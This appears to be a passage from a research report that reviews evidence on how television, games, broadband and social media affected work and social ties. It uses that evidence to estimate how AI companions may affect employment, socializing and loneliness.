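American television stations opened market by market in the 1940s and 1950s. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* describes how earlier research used this staggered rollout, and regulators' interruptions to it, as a natural experiment. The date when a town got television depended partly on government decisions, so it was less closely tied to the town's economy than the opening of a cinema would be. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, combined data on the rollout and local signal strength with Social Security records of work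 histories.

The American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025) reports that a station launch reduced the probability of working by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, mainly because older people retired sooner. On average, people retired about two months earlier. Among people over 50, employment fell by about 0.3 points, and the effect grew over the following years. Among younger workers, the estimate was about a third as large and could easily be zero.

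The difference between age groups is plausible, because a 62-year-old with savings can stop work a little sooner at a modest cost, while a 25-year-old who stops loses both pay and experience. The 0.3-point fall is the effect of one station, and many places eventually had several. If each of three stations had the same effect, employment among people over 50 would fall by 0.9 points, though the first station probably mattered most because people had nothing to watch before it.

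Fenton and Koenig conclude that entertainment has affected overall trends in work less than earlier models suggested. Television became a very large part of leisure, with young men spending more than 17 hours a week on television and movies in the 2004–2007 diaries. A technology can therefore take up a lot of time without greatly changing how much people work.

Better television can raise employment. Nieto (2025), in *Television and the Labor Supply*, studied Britain's switch from analog to digital television, which happened at different times in different places. An earlier version of the paper, *Television and the Labour Supply*, compares more than 40,000 small areas and finds that the switch made people more likely to have a job. Most of the gain came from mothers taking part-time work. Children watched more television, and their mothers did less housework and felt less burdened. Entertainment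 that keeps one member of a family busy can free another to work, and a forecast based only on the viewer's own choices would miss this.

### Did screens take young men's work?

In *Disengaged*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) dispute the leisure-luxury account of young men. They studied Americans aged 21 to 30 who were not in school and had no four-year degree. Among the men, labor-force participation (the share working or looking for work) fell by 3.2 percentage points between 2005–2007 and 2015–2019.

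They first used time diaries to see what single men in this group gave up for screens. Between 2003–2007 and 2015–2019, the men's games and leisure computer use rose by 35 minutes a day, and they spent 34 of those minutes alone. Television fell by 26 minutes and in-person socializing by 11, while sleep and personal care rose by 22. Paid work fell by only 4 minutes, from around 280. Dividing 4 by 35 gives a displacement ratio for work of about 0.1. The same calculation for the leisure-luxury estimate, using the whole rise in computing, gives about 0.3.

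The 4-minute change is weak evidence because it comes from comparing 1,446 diaries from the early period with 959 from the later one, and many of them cover days off. If daily work has a standard deviation of about four and a half hours, the 90% margin of error on the change is roughly 18 minutes either way. The leisure-luxury estimate of 50 minutes a week is only about 7 minutes a day, so the diaries are consistent both with no effect on work and with an effect larger than that estimate.

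Hudson and Moscoso Boedo then looked at marriage. Married men are more likely to be in the labor force than single men, so participation falls when fewer men marry, even if neither group changes its behavior. Participation for the whole group is a weighted average:

overall rate = married share × married men's rate + single share × single men's rate

| Men aged 21 to 30 without a degree | 2005–2007 | 2015–2019 |
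|---|---|---|
| Share married | 31.7% | 21.1% |
| Married men's participation | 93.17% | 92.98% |
| Single men's participation | 84.90% | 82.04% |
| Overall participation | 87.52% | 84.35% |

If both participation rates had stayed at their 2005–2007 levels and only the married share had changed, the overall rate would have been 0.211 × 93.17 + 0.789 × 84.90, or about 86.65%. That is 0.87 points below the starting level, or 28% of the 3.17-point fall.

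The calculation can also start from 2015–2019 and work backward. If the married share had stayed at 31.7% while the participation rates changed as they did, the overall rate would have been 85.5%, about 1.15 points above the actual figure. By this method, the decline in marriage accounts for 36% of the fall. The two answers differ because the gap between married and single men widened from 8.3 to 10.9 points, and there is no reason to prefer one gap to the other. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo therefore attribute about a third of the fall to fewer men being married.

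The other two thirds came almost entirely from single men, whose participation fell by 2.9 points. That decline had started before 2007 and did not speed up when smartphones arrived. This is evidence against a sudden effect from smartphones, but games and computers improved gradually, so their effect might not show up as a break in the trend.

The same calculation for women gives the opposite result. Among women of the same age and education, the married share fell from 41.4% to 30.0%, and labor force participation rose by 3.2 points. Single women in this group are 15 to 16 points more likely than married women to participate, so the fall in marriage accounts for 54–58% of the rise. Any technology that reduces marriage could therefore lower young men's participation and raise young women's, leaving the total almost unchanged.

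The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't show cause. If a factory closed and ten men lost both their jobs and their chance of marrying, the calculation would attribute part of the fall in participation to marriage, although the closure caused both the job losses and the missed marriages. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that the gap reflects more than which men get married, because married men and women both do more total work than single ones once housework and childcare are counted. But job losses among men could produce the same pattern, since fewer marriages would also leave more single women, who are more often in paid work than married women.

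The decline in marriage could also explain some of the fall in hours. In the diaries, married men without a degree did 68 more minutes of paid work a day than single men in 2005–2007 and 80 more in 2015–2019. The share of these men who were married fell by 10.6 percentage points, which would lower the group's average by 7 to 8.5 minutes a day, or 50 to 60 minutes a week. In the leisure-luxury model, better computing accounts for about 50 minutes a week, although that figure also covers graduates. The two effects may overlap. If screens keep some men single and single men work less, adding the estimates together would count that effect twice.

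### Kimbrough's objection and the replies to it

Kimbrough tested whether men leave jobs to play games. The men had reported their work status in the Current Population Survey two to five months earlier, so he could identify those who had recently stopped working. From 2010 to 2017, employed men in their twenties played games for 3.0 hours a week. Men who had recently left a job and were not looking for another played for 4.1 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. Men who had been out of the labor force for longer played for 10.4 hours.

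Kimbrough reasons that if games were drawing men out of work, men who had just left work would play much more than men with jobs. They don't, so he considers weaker demand from employers a more likely cause. He also found that young men who were neither employed nor students spent at least an hour less per week on games, television and streaming combined in 2013–2017 than in 2003–2007.

This evidence may not rule out an effect of games on work. Most people who lose a job don't choose to, so a group of recent leavers could look like other workers even if a few of them had quit for games. Better games could also slow men's return to work rather than cause them to leave. The 10.4 hours is consistent with that, but also with men playing more because they have been idle for longer, and single-day diaries can't separate the two. Kimbrough also leaves out leisure computer use, which Aguiar and colleagues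 count, so he may miss part of the appeal of screens.

The two sides mainly dispute whether leisure explains nearly half of the decline in work or almost none of it. They disagree less about labor demand than it appears. Aguiar and colleagues write that their approach "in no way excludes the influence of labor demand".

### Jobs, health and opioids

Many other things changed over the same years. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, reviewed the evidence on why the share of Americans aged 16 and over with a job fell from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018. The aging of the population alone would have lowered the share by 3.8 points, nearly the whole fall. Lower employment among people aged 16 to 54 lowered it by another 2.7 points, but rising employment among older people offset much of that.

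Among the causes whose effects Abraham and Kearney could measure, the largest were competition from Chinese imports and the spread of robots, both of which reduced employers' demand for workers. The growth of disability insurance came next. Higher minimum wages and the larger number of people with prison records had modest effects. Abraham and Kearney could not reach a clear conclusion about opioids, leisure technology, changing social norms or the difficulty of arranging child care. Existing studies had not measured these effects well enough to show whether they were large or small.

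Health's effect on work is hard to measure in this way because work can also affect health. Pain or opioid use can stop someone from working, and losing a job can lead to either. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite research by the economist Alan Krueger that emphasizes pain, disability and opioids. These problems would mainly affect single men's participation, where two thirds of the decline occurred.

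Among men aged 25 to 34, employment fell by 6.9 percentage points for those with only a high-school diploma and by 2.3 for college graduates. This gap may partly reflect weaker demand from employers, since games and streaming reached both groups while trade and automation hurt less-educated workers more. But better leisure could also have a larger effect on people with low pay, because they lose less income by working less.

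Employment also rose during the recovery from the recession, even as home entertainment improved. Slides for the review's earlier version, *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney 2018), put the share of people with a job at 59.7% in 2016. Two more years of economic growth raised it by 0.7 points, although the population was aging. At least some of the people without jobs were evidently waiting for better work.

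The rise in employment among older people is the hardest trend to reconcile with the view that better entertainment reduces work. Over two decades in which people gained streaming, smartphones and social media, employment rose from 57.7% to 63.1% at ages 55 to 64, and from 11.9% to 18.9% at 65 and over. Fenton and Koenig's result may still hold, because these people might have worked even longer without the new entertainment. But a forecaster who extrapolated from television alone would have wrongly predicted a fall in their employment.

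### Cheaper recreation and faster internet

Economists who compare countries find larger effects than the television study did. Kopytov and colleagues built a model in which hours of work depend on both wages and the price of recreation, such as televisions, toys and movie tickets. They estimate that each 1% fall in the price of recreation reduces hours by 0.24%. Recreation prices fell by an average of 1.48% a year across countries, after inflation. This implies that cheaper recreation lowered hours by about 0.36% a year, about a third of the effect they attribute to rising wages.

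For American men, they multiply a 0.70% yearly fall in recreation prices by the same 0.24 and get a predicted fall in hours of 0.17% a year. Men's hours per person have fallen by about 0.25% a year since 1979, so cheaper recreation would explain about 70% of the decline. But when they add household goods such as appliances to the model, the estimate drops from 0.24 to about 0.15, and the share explained falls to about 40%. They also cite an earlier model in which cheaper recreation accounts for only 7% of the fall in American hours from 1900 to 1950.

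The economists also checked the relationship within the United States. Young adults without a high-school diploma spend much of their recreation budget on audio and video products, which have become 60% cheaper since 1980. Older people with advanced degrees spend more on lessons, memberships and admissions, which have become about 20% more expensive. The economists estimate that a 1% fall in recreation prices reduces hours worked by 0.4%, using spending patterns from the 1980s to predict how each group's prices would change.

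In 1990, the older, highly educated group worked 49% more hours than the young, less-educated one, and by 2016 it worked 57% more. In the model, the gap would have narrowed to 44% if recreation prices had not changed. The comparison is open to doubt because the group whose entertainment became cheaper also lost the most from the decline of factory work. The economists adjust for wages and, in separate tests, for how many people in each group had worked in manufacturing, but these adjustments may miss other reasons why jobs became scarce.

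Studies of internet access generally don't find that it reduced work. In the research that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo review, faster internet either raised employment in rich countries or had no effect on it. Home broadband raised married women's labor force participation, and subsidized broadband raised employment among low-income Americans. Other studies found that broadband helped employers and workers find each other, or raised employment where it made skilled workers more productive. In Africa, fast internet raised employment substantially.

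These studies measure net effects. Broadband brought games and video into the home, but it also brought job listings and remote work, so a finding of no effect could combine a loss of work from better leisure with an equal gain from easier job search and remote work. The net effect is the relevant one for forecasting total employment, but it gives only a lower limit on how much better leisure by itself reduces work. The same applies to AI, which also has both leisure and work uses.

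### A range for forecasting

The ranges below are for one extra dose of better leisure, on top of the improvement in the baseline. For people under 50, a dose is as large as the improvement in games and computers from 2004–2007 to 2014–2017. For people over 50, it is as large as the improvement that came with the arrival of television.

| Group | Change in hours | Change in share working | Central estimate for hours |
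|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 21 to 30 | 0 to −2.2% | 0 to −1 point | −1% |
| Women aged 21 to 30 | 0 to −1% | 0 to −0.4 points | −0.4% |
| Adults aged 31 to 50 | 0 to −1% | 0 to −0.4 points | −0.2% |
| Adults over 50 | 0 to −1.5% | 0 to −0.9 points | −0.5% |

These estimates are judgments, and the central ones are deliberately closer to zero than to the largest published effects. For young men, the top of the range is the leisure-luxury estimate. The central figure is less than half of that, because that estimate relies on the assumption that an extra dollar matters no more to men who work less, and because television's measured effect was smaller than models had implied. A 1% fall in hours worked is about 22 minutes a week.

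For young women and adults aged 31 to 50, the top of the range comes from Kopytov and colleagues. Using their lower estimate of 0.15, work hours fall by about 1% if recreation prices fall 0.7% a year for a decade. The central figures are smaller because Aguiar and colleagues found an effect of 0.8% for young women and almost none for older adults. Parents could even work more, as mothers did in Britain. For people over 50, the central figure corresponds to the effect of one television station, and the top figure to the effect of three. The participation figures for the younger groups assume that half of any lost hours come from people who stop working.

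The table leaves out work lost because fewer people marry. Among people in their twenties without a degree, each one-percentage-point fall in the married share lowers men's labor force participation by about 0.1 percentage points and raises women's by about 0.15. A forecaster who expects AI partners to reduce marriage can add this effect, but should then use the lower half of the range for young men to avoid counting the same hours twice.

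### What differs for AI

Television and games did little to change what most people earned, but AI could change wages a great deal, and the effect on work could be larger than any in the table. Kopytov and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of yearly wage growth lowers the growth of hours worked by 0.44 points across countries and 0.28 points in American data, because richer people choose more leisure. At those rates, if AI raised pay by an extra 1% a year for ten years, hours would fall by roughly 3 to 4%. But the wage effect mostly disappears in simpler versions of their analysis, so higher wages might not reduce hours at all.

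A forecaster should not count jobs lost to AI as an effect of better leisure. But by making the days less lonely, an AI companion could affect how long someone who loses a job stays out of work.

AI might affect retirement more than television did. People who retire often lose daily contact with co-workers, and an AI companion could replace more of that contact than television could because it can hold a conversation. But older people are less likely than young adults to turn to chatbots for emotional support, so the effect could be delayed.

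Wages are better evidence than prices, which won't settle the question because a free chatbot costs the same after it improves. If people work less because leisure has improved, employers have to offer more to fill the same jobs, so pay and vacancies rise as hours fall. If employers need fewer people, pay and vacancies fall along with hours. This comparison is most useful in jobs that AI barely touches, such as plumbing or nursing, because AI has had little direct effect on what employers will pay for them. The case that leisure was responsible would be much stronger if young plumbers cut their hours while their pay and the number of open jobs rose, and if those who used AI companions most cut their hours most.

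## What television and the internet did to social ties

Television had only a small effect on how much people worked. Its effect on social life could be larger, because people lose no pay when they skip a club meeting. The history of television and the internet gives rough estimates of how much time with other people an hour of use displaces.

### Putnam's claim about television

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described a decline in social capital, meaning the networks, shared habits and trust that help people act together. According to the summary of his account in *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022), civic engagement and trust began to fall in the United States in the 1960s and fell much faster in the 1990s. Putnam suggested that home entertainment, first television and later video players and computer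 games, took time that people had spent with others.

Weak social ties may lead people to watch more television, rather than the other way around. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) gives the example of a village whose head is bad at organizing things. The village would have few social groups, and people would watch more television because there was little else to do. Putnam acknowledged that evidence of cause and effect was scarce. According to Olken, Putnam relied on a single study for that evidence, Tannis MacBeth Williams's 1986 book on the arrival of television in three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. With only three towns, a new employer or a closed community hall in one of them could produce the same difference as the arrival of television.

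American television stations opened in the 1940s and 1950s, but the decline began in the 1960s. If people had simply watched television instead of going to clubs, clubs should have shrunk as soon as people bought sets. The delay fits better with a slow effect, such as children who grew up with television joining fewer groups as adults, or with some other cause. The rollout studies that measured television's effect on retirement can't show which explanation is right, because detailed records of Americans' social lives in the 1950s are scarce.

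### More channels in Javanese villages

Olken found better conditions for a test in Indonesia. In 2003 and 2004 he surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block television signals, so similar villages in the same district may receive different numbers of channels. After leaving out two outlying subdistricts of 155, he found that reception had little relation to 24 other characteristics, such as the number of schools and mosques in 1990, before private television arrived.

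Villagers could receive about five channels on average. Each extra channel added 14 minutes a day to the three hours they already spent on television and radio, about half of it on each. The average village had 179 social groups, including neighborhood associations, prayer groups and savings clubs. Villages had about 7% fewer groups for each extra channel. Attendance per adult, as reported by local leaders, was also about 11% lower for each extra channel. Villagers themselves reported attending about one fewer meeting every three months, from an average of 23, although that difference could be due to chance.

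These figures give a displacement ratio if we assume a meeting length. Fourteen extra minutes a day add up to about 1,300 minutes over three months. If a meeting takes 90 minutes, missing one gives a ratio of 90 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.07. The leaders' figures give about 0.08. Three-hour meetings would double both ratios. Radio lowers the ratio because people can listen while doing something else.

Olken found that visits between friends and neighbors, which the ratio leaves out, if anything also fell where reception was better. So villagers don't seem to have been skipping meetings to watch together at a friend's house. The drop was largest for visits to and from households without a television. This looks like a spillover, in which people without a set saw less of their neighbors when better reception made the neighbors' sets more interesting.

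Television also reduced trust. About 25% of villagers said that people in general can be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by 3.6 percentage points. Having less time for meetings would not obviously reduce trust, so television may have changed attitudes too, either through its content or because people knew one another less well.

Villages with good reception might always have been less sociable, so Olken also used national surveys from before and after private stations began broadcasting in 1993. Until then, Indonesians outside the capital had one state channel. Each channel that a subdistrict gained by 2003 lowered the share of people who took part in any social organization in a three-month period by 2.4 percentage points. The comparison over time and the comparison between villages both indicate that television reduced participation.

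There is less support for Putnam's further claim that weaker social ties lead to worse government. The villages were building roads with public money, and each extra television channel cut attendance at the planning and accounting meetings by about 3%. But about as many people spoke at the meetings, and the gap between a road's official cost and engineers' estimate of its actual cost was no larger.

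Americans were watching about 165 minutes of television a day by 2011. If each minute displaced 0.07 minutes of group meetings, television would displace almost 12 minutes of meetings a day, or nearly one 90-minute meeting a week. The size of the effect Putnam claimed is therefore plausible. The calculation assumes that the first hour of television displaces the same things as an extra channel in a village that already has five, which nobody has shown.

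### The Internet Paradox

Early research on the internet shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a technology's first users. In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one to two years online. *Internet paradox* (1998) reports that using the internet reduced social involvement and psychological well-being. The researchers called this a paradox because the families used the internet heavily for communication, which usually has good effects.

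The team then followed up 208 people from the original sample after three years. According to *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), the negative effects had faded, except for the effect on stress. The researchers weren't sure why, Carnegie Mellon News (2001) reports. The team also surveyed 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998 and 1999. Among them, using the internet generally improved communication, social involvement and well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of social support benefited, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

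Kraut's team suggested that the participants had matured and begun to use the internet differently. The internet had also changed. A Pittsburgh family that went online in 1995 would have found few of its friends and relatives there, but many more a few years later.

The original effects may also have been partly due to chance, although Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) call them small but reliable in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*. In a sample of 169 people, a correlation has a 90% margin of error of about 0.13, and the true margin is wider because members of the same household tend to resemble one another. Small effects that barely reach statistical significance often shrink or disappear when researchers test them again.

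These explanations have different implications for AI. If luck was the reason, small studies of AI companions from the first few years deserve the same caution, whether they find harm or benefit. If people learned to use the internet better, AI users may learn too. But if the effects faded because friends and relatives went online, there is little reason to expect the effects of AI companions to fade the same way. The internet became more useful for keeping in touch with relatives as more of them got email, but an AI companion doesn't bring its user closer to relatives who also have one.

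The difference between extraverts and introverts matters at least as much. Even when the average effect is near zero, sociable people may gain while isolated people lose. If isolated people are more likely to turn to AI for company, a study of typical chatbot users could miss most of the harm.

### What a minute online replaces

Time diaries can directly measure displacement. Wallsten (2013), in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, used about 124,000 diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2011. He compared people who spent more and less time using a computer for leisure on the diary day, adjusting for age, income, education, job, day of the week and other differences.

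Each extra minute online was associated with about 16 fewer seconds of work, 7 fewer of television, 7 fewer of sleep and personal care, 6 fewer of travel and 3 fewer of in-person socializing. The estimate for socializing was 0.054 fewer minutes per extra minute online, with a 90% range of about 0.04 to 0.06. Including parties raises the estimate to 0.07.

Americans socialize for only about half an hour a day, so a new activity that drew evenly on all 16 waking hours would take about 2 seconds from socializing for each minute spent on it. Wallsten's estimate for online leisure is somewhat higher, at 3 seconds. Socializing made up about 13% of leisure time in 2011 but 18% of the leisure that online time displaced, while television made up 56% of leisure time but only 41% of the displaced leisure. Relative to the time people spent on each, online leisure in those years therefore displaced socializing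 a little more readily than it displaced television.

Among people aged 15 to 19, each minute online was associated with 18 fewer seconds of education and 5 fewer seconds of work. Among people in their thirties, it was associated with about 22 fewer seconds of work and slightly less education. Forecasters should therefore expect AI leisure to take much more time from teenagers' homework than from their jobs.

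All of these figures are correlations. Wallsten points out that people who can't sleep may go online, which would make it look as if the internet had reduced their sleep. Similarly, someone with no plans on a Saturday may go online because they are alone, which would make the true ratio for socializing smaller than 0.054. Forman (2015), in *Comment on "What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?"*, adds that the diaries' category for leisure computer use leaves out online video, email and games. It came to 13 minutes a day, compared with nearly two hours a day of home internet use in other data.

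The 0.054 estimate may also be too low. It is a tenth of the 0.54 implied by changes in time use between 2003 and 2024, and it would explain only 0.9 of the 8.8 minutes of daily socializing lost over that period. Other causes, such as the pandemic, probably account for much of the gap, but Wallsten's method also misses spillovers. If a woman's friends stay in to use their computers, she sees less of them whether or not she goes online herself, so comparing her diary with theirs on the same day shows no difference. Olken's comparison of whole villages includes such losses.

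### Broadband in Britain and Germany

Geraci and colleagues used Britain's telephone network as a natural experiment. Broadband ran mostly over copper wires laid from local exchanges in the 1930s. Distance from the exchange did not affect phone calls, but it greatly slowed internet connections. The economists matched the locations of exchanges to a survey that interviewed the same people every year, and compared how the habits of people living nearer to and farther from an exchange changed once broadband took off in 2005.

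Living 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange reduced the chance of belonging to or taking part in a civic organization by 4.7%, or about 1.3 percentage points from a base of 28%. Participation fell by 19% in political parties, though from a base of less than 3%, and by about 10% in voluntary service groups. The economists estimate that faster connections led roughly 450,000 people to stop participating. The effect hardly faded, from 4.9% in 2005–2008 to 4.1% in 2010–2017, so the recovery seen in the Pittsburgh families does not always happen.

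The size of the effect is hard to explain. People 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange were only about 0.9 percentage points more likely to report having broadband. That is less than the 1.3-point fall in participation, so the effect can't have come only from people who got broadband because they lived closer. Unless the survey answers about broadband are wrong, it must have come mainly from faster connections among people who already had it. Geraci and colleagues note that many people didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband. The survey did not record minutes of leisure, so the study can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio.

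Friendship held up better than civic life. About 46% of people met friends at least once a week or so, and distance from the exchange made no measurable difference. The margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.8 percentage points unlikely for people living 1.8 kilometers closer. However, the survey stopped asking this question after 2008, before smartphones and social media had spread widely. The question would also miss someone who cut back from four evenings a week with friends to two, since both count as meeting at least weekly.

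In parts of East Germany, many households could not get broadband because the glass fiber that the state telephone company had laid in the 1990s turned out to be incompatible with it. *Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2011), a similar study, used this gap in access and found no evidence that the internet reduced social capital, even in civic life. Children's social activities increased.

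Geraci and colleagues suggest that Britons and Germans used the internet differently. In 2005, Britons were more likely than Germans to go online for shopping, games and other private entertainment, while Germans were more likely to use it to keep in touch with people and follow public affairs. Germans were also already more active in community life. This is only a comparison of two countries, but the explanation fits the results in Java and Pittsburgh. If it is right, AI used alone for entertainment should have effects closer to those in Britain, and AI that helps people organize a street party could have effects closer to those in Germany.

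### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had randomly chosen Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users spent less time online and more time socializing with family and friends, so Facebook had been replacing some of their time with other people. They also watched more television alone. Some of the time people spend on a new medium therefore comes from an older one, and they go back to the older one when they stop using the new one.

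People who left Facebook reported higher well-being, and they still used it much less after the experiment ended. In the phone experiment described earlier, app use also stayed lower after the payments stopped. If AI companions work the same way, a short break could have lasting effects.

The next trials were much larger. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) drew on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the economists who worked on it, report that leaving reduced political participation, mainly online. Much of the activity took place on the screen, whereas we would expect from Putnam's argument that people become more active in civic life when they put a screen away.

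Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) used two large trials before the same election to measure how leaving Facebook or Instagram affected an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than people who left for only the first week, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The equivalent difference for Instagram was 0.041. In exploratory breakdowns, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

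A trial in which a few people leave Facebook probably understates how much socializing would return if everyone left, because someone who quits alone may miss invitations that friends still send through the site. Quitting an AI companion doesn't cut anyone off from friends in this way, so a trial of quitting one should understate the effect less. Neither kind of trial captures the socializing people lose when their friends stay in with their own screens.

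### Displacement ratios compared

The ranges in the table include only sampling error, so the ratios from diaries are more uncertain than they look.

| Technology | Comparison | Activity lost | Ratio | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio, Java (Olken) | Villages with better and worse reception | Group meetings, assumed to last 90 minutes | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
| Leisure computer use, US, 2003–2011 (Wallsten) | Different people in the same years | In-person socializing | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
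| Games and leisure computer use, single US men aged 21 to 30 without a degree (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo) | 2003–2007 with 2015–2019 | In-person socializing | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.5 |
| Games and leisure computer use, US ages 15 and over (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo) | 2003 with 2024 | In-person socializing | 0.5 | Not calculated |
| Facebook, US (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues) | Randomized trial | Socializing with family and friends | Above 0 | Not calculated |
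| Broadband, Britain (Geraci and colleagues) | Homes nearer to and farther from an exchange | Civic groups, with no clear loss of time with friends | Minutes not recorded | Not calculated |

The third row divides the 11 minutes of socializing that these men lost by their 35 extra minutes of computer time. Like the fourth row, it counts the whole decline as an effect of screens, so it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

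Television is the best precedent for AI-made shows and music, because it also fills evenings at home and doesn't respond to the viewer. Games are closer to AI characters, because both respond to the user and people often play alone, as the young single men did. Broadband and Facebook are poorer precedents, because people used them partly to reach one another, which offset some of the social contact they displaced. An AI companion does the same only if it encourages its user to contact other people.

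The ratio for AI companionship could be higher than television's, because someone who talks over a bad day with an AI companion may not call a friend. It could also be lower, since people who turn to AI because they have nobody to call have little time with others to lose.

For AI companionship, a ratio of 0.1 is a reasonable starting point, with a range from 0 to 0.3. It is slightly above the estimates from Java and from American diaries because the diary comparison misses spillovers and because AI can replace conversation itself. The top of the range is the ratio for the young single men. In the invented town, where users spent 30 minutes a day with an AI companion, a ratio of 0.1 means each user would lose 3 minutes of socializing a day instead of 6. The average loss per adult would fall from 1.2 minutes a day to 0.6, or 2% of the baseline.

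Olken's ratio already includes spillovers from friends who stay home, because it compares whole villages. A forecaster who relies on Wallsten's ratio has to add an allowance for them.

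## What studies of AI use show about human contact and loneliness

The displacement ratio of 0.1 comes from television, games and the early internet. Since 2023, researchers have also run experiments with AI, and a few have followed users for a year. Most of these studies measure how lonely people feel, but forecasting in-person socializing requires data on how much time they spend with others. The two can change independently. For example, a widower who talks to an AI every evening may feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

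### Fifteen minutes to a week

Chatting with an AI makes people feel less lonely for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Everyone rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

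| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting alone | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. It did about 12 points better than sitting alone, but only about 4 points better than watching YouTube. With groups this small, the 4-point gap could be due to chance. YouTube is the more realistic comparison, since few lonely people spend an evening without a phone or television.

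In a second experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt each day. Each chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 points on average. After chatting, the companion users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the other group. Before each chat, they were about as lonely as that group, so the relief seems to have worn off by the next day.

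Neither experiment measured time with other people. The researchers also studied 3,201 conversations from a companion app and found that users mentioned being lonely in about 5% of them. Those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others. Lonely people may therefore account for a larger share of the time spent with AI companions than of the users, so an average displacement ratio should give them extra weight.

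### Two to six weeks

In longer trials, the average benefit is small or absent. Li (2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Those who texted another student became about 9% less lonely (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The chatbot was no better than the journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

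De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could explain part of the gap. A fellow student can also become a friend and introduce others, which a chatbot can't do. The trial is therefore a poor test of the effect of conversation alone, though it fairly tests what a student gives up by texting an AI instead of a classmate. It doesn't show how often students make that choice.

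In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had some of their 183 participants chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day and the rest play word games. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. These reports were people's own judgments of how much Replika had helped or harmed those relationships, so they are weak evidence that the relationships changed.

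A much larger trial varied how warm the AI was. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Scores on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection were 0.04 standard deviations better with the warmer versions than with the colder ones (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). A warmer AI therefore probably did little social harm over the month, but this randomized comparison was only between versions of the AI. The only participants who barely used the AI were 1,506 others who talked to it once, and Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between that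 group and the four-week group.

In the trial's first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about parting with the AI, especially the warmer versions. Users of the warmer versions also ended the month about 6 points more interested in seeking AI company in future. About 23% of all participants came to like the AI less while finding it harder to part with. People may therefore keep using AI companions after the novelty fades. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

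Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran the trial that most directly measured time with other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied the topics and whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. On average, loneliness and a questionnaire score for socializing with family and friends both fell very slightly. Every participant used ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

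People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might talk to ChatGPT more and go out less. Random assignment can't settle whether ChatGPT use caused these differences either, because it changed usage too little. People assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, and those assigned to type used it for 4.4. If each minute of use displaced 0.1 minutes of socializing, the extra 1.8 minutes would reduce socializing by about 11 seconds a day, far too little for a questionnaire to detect.

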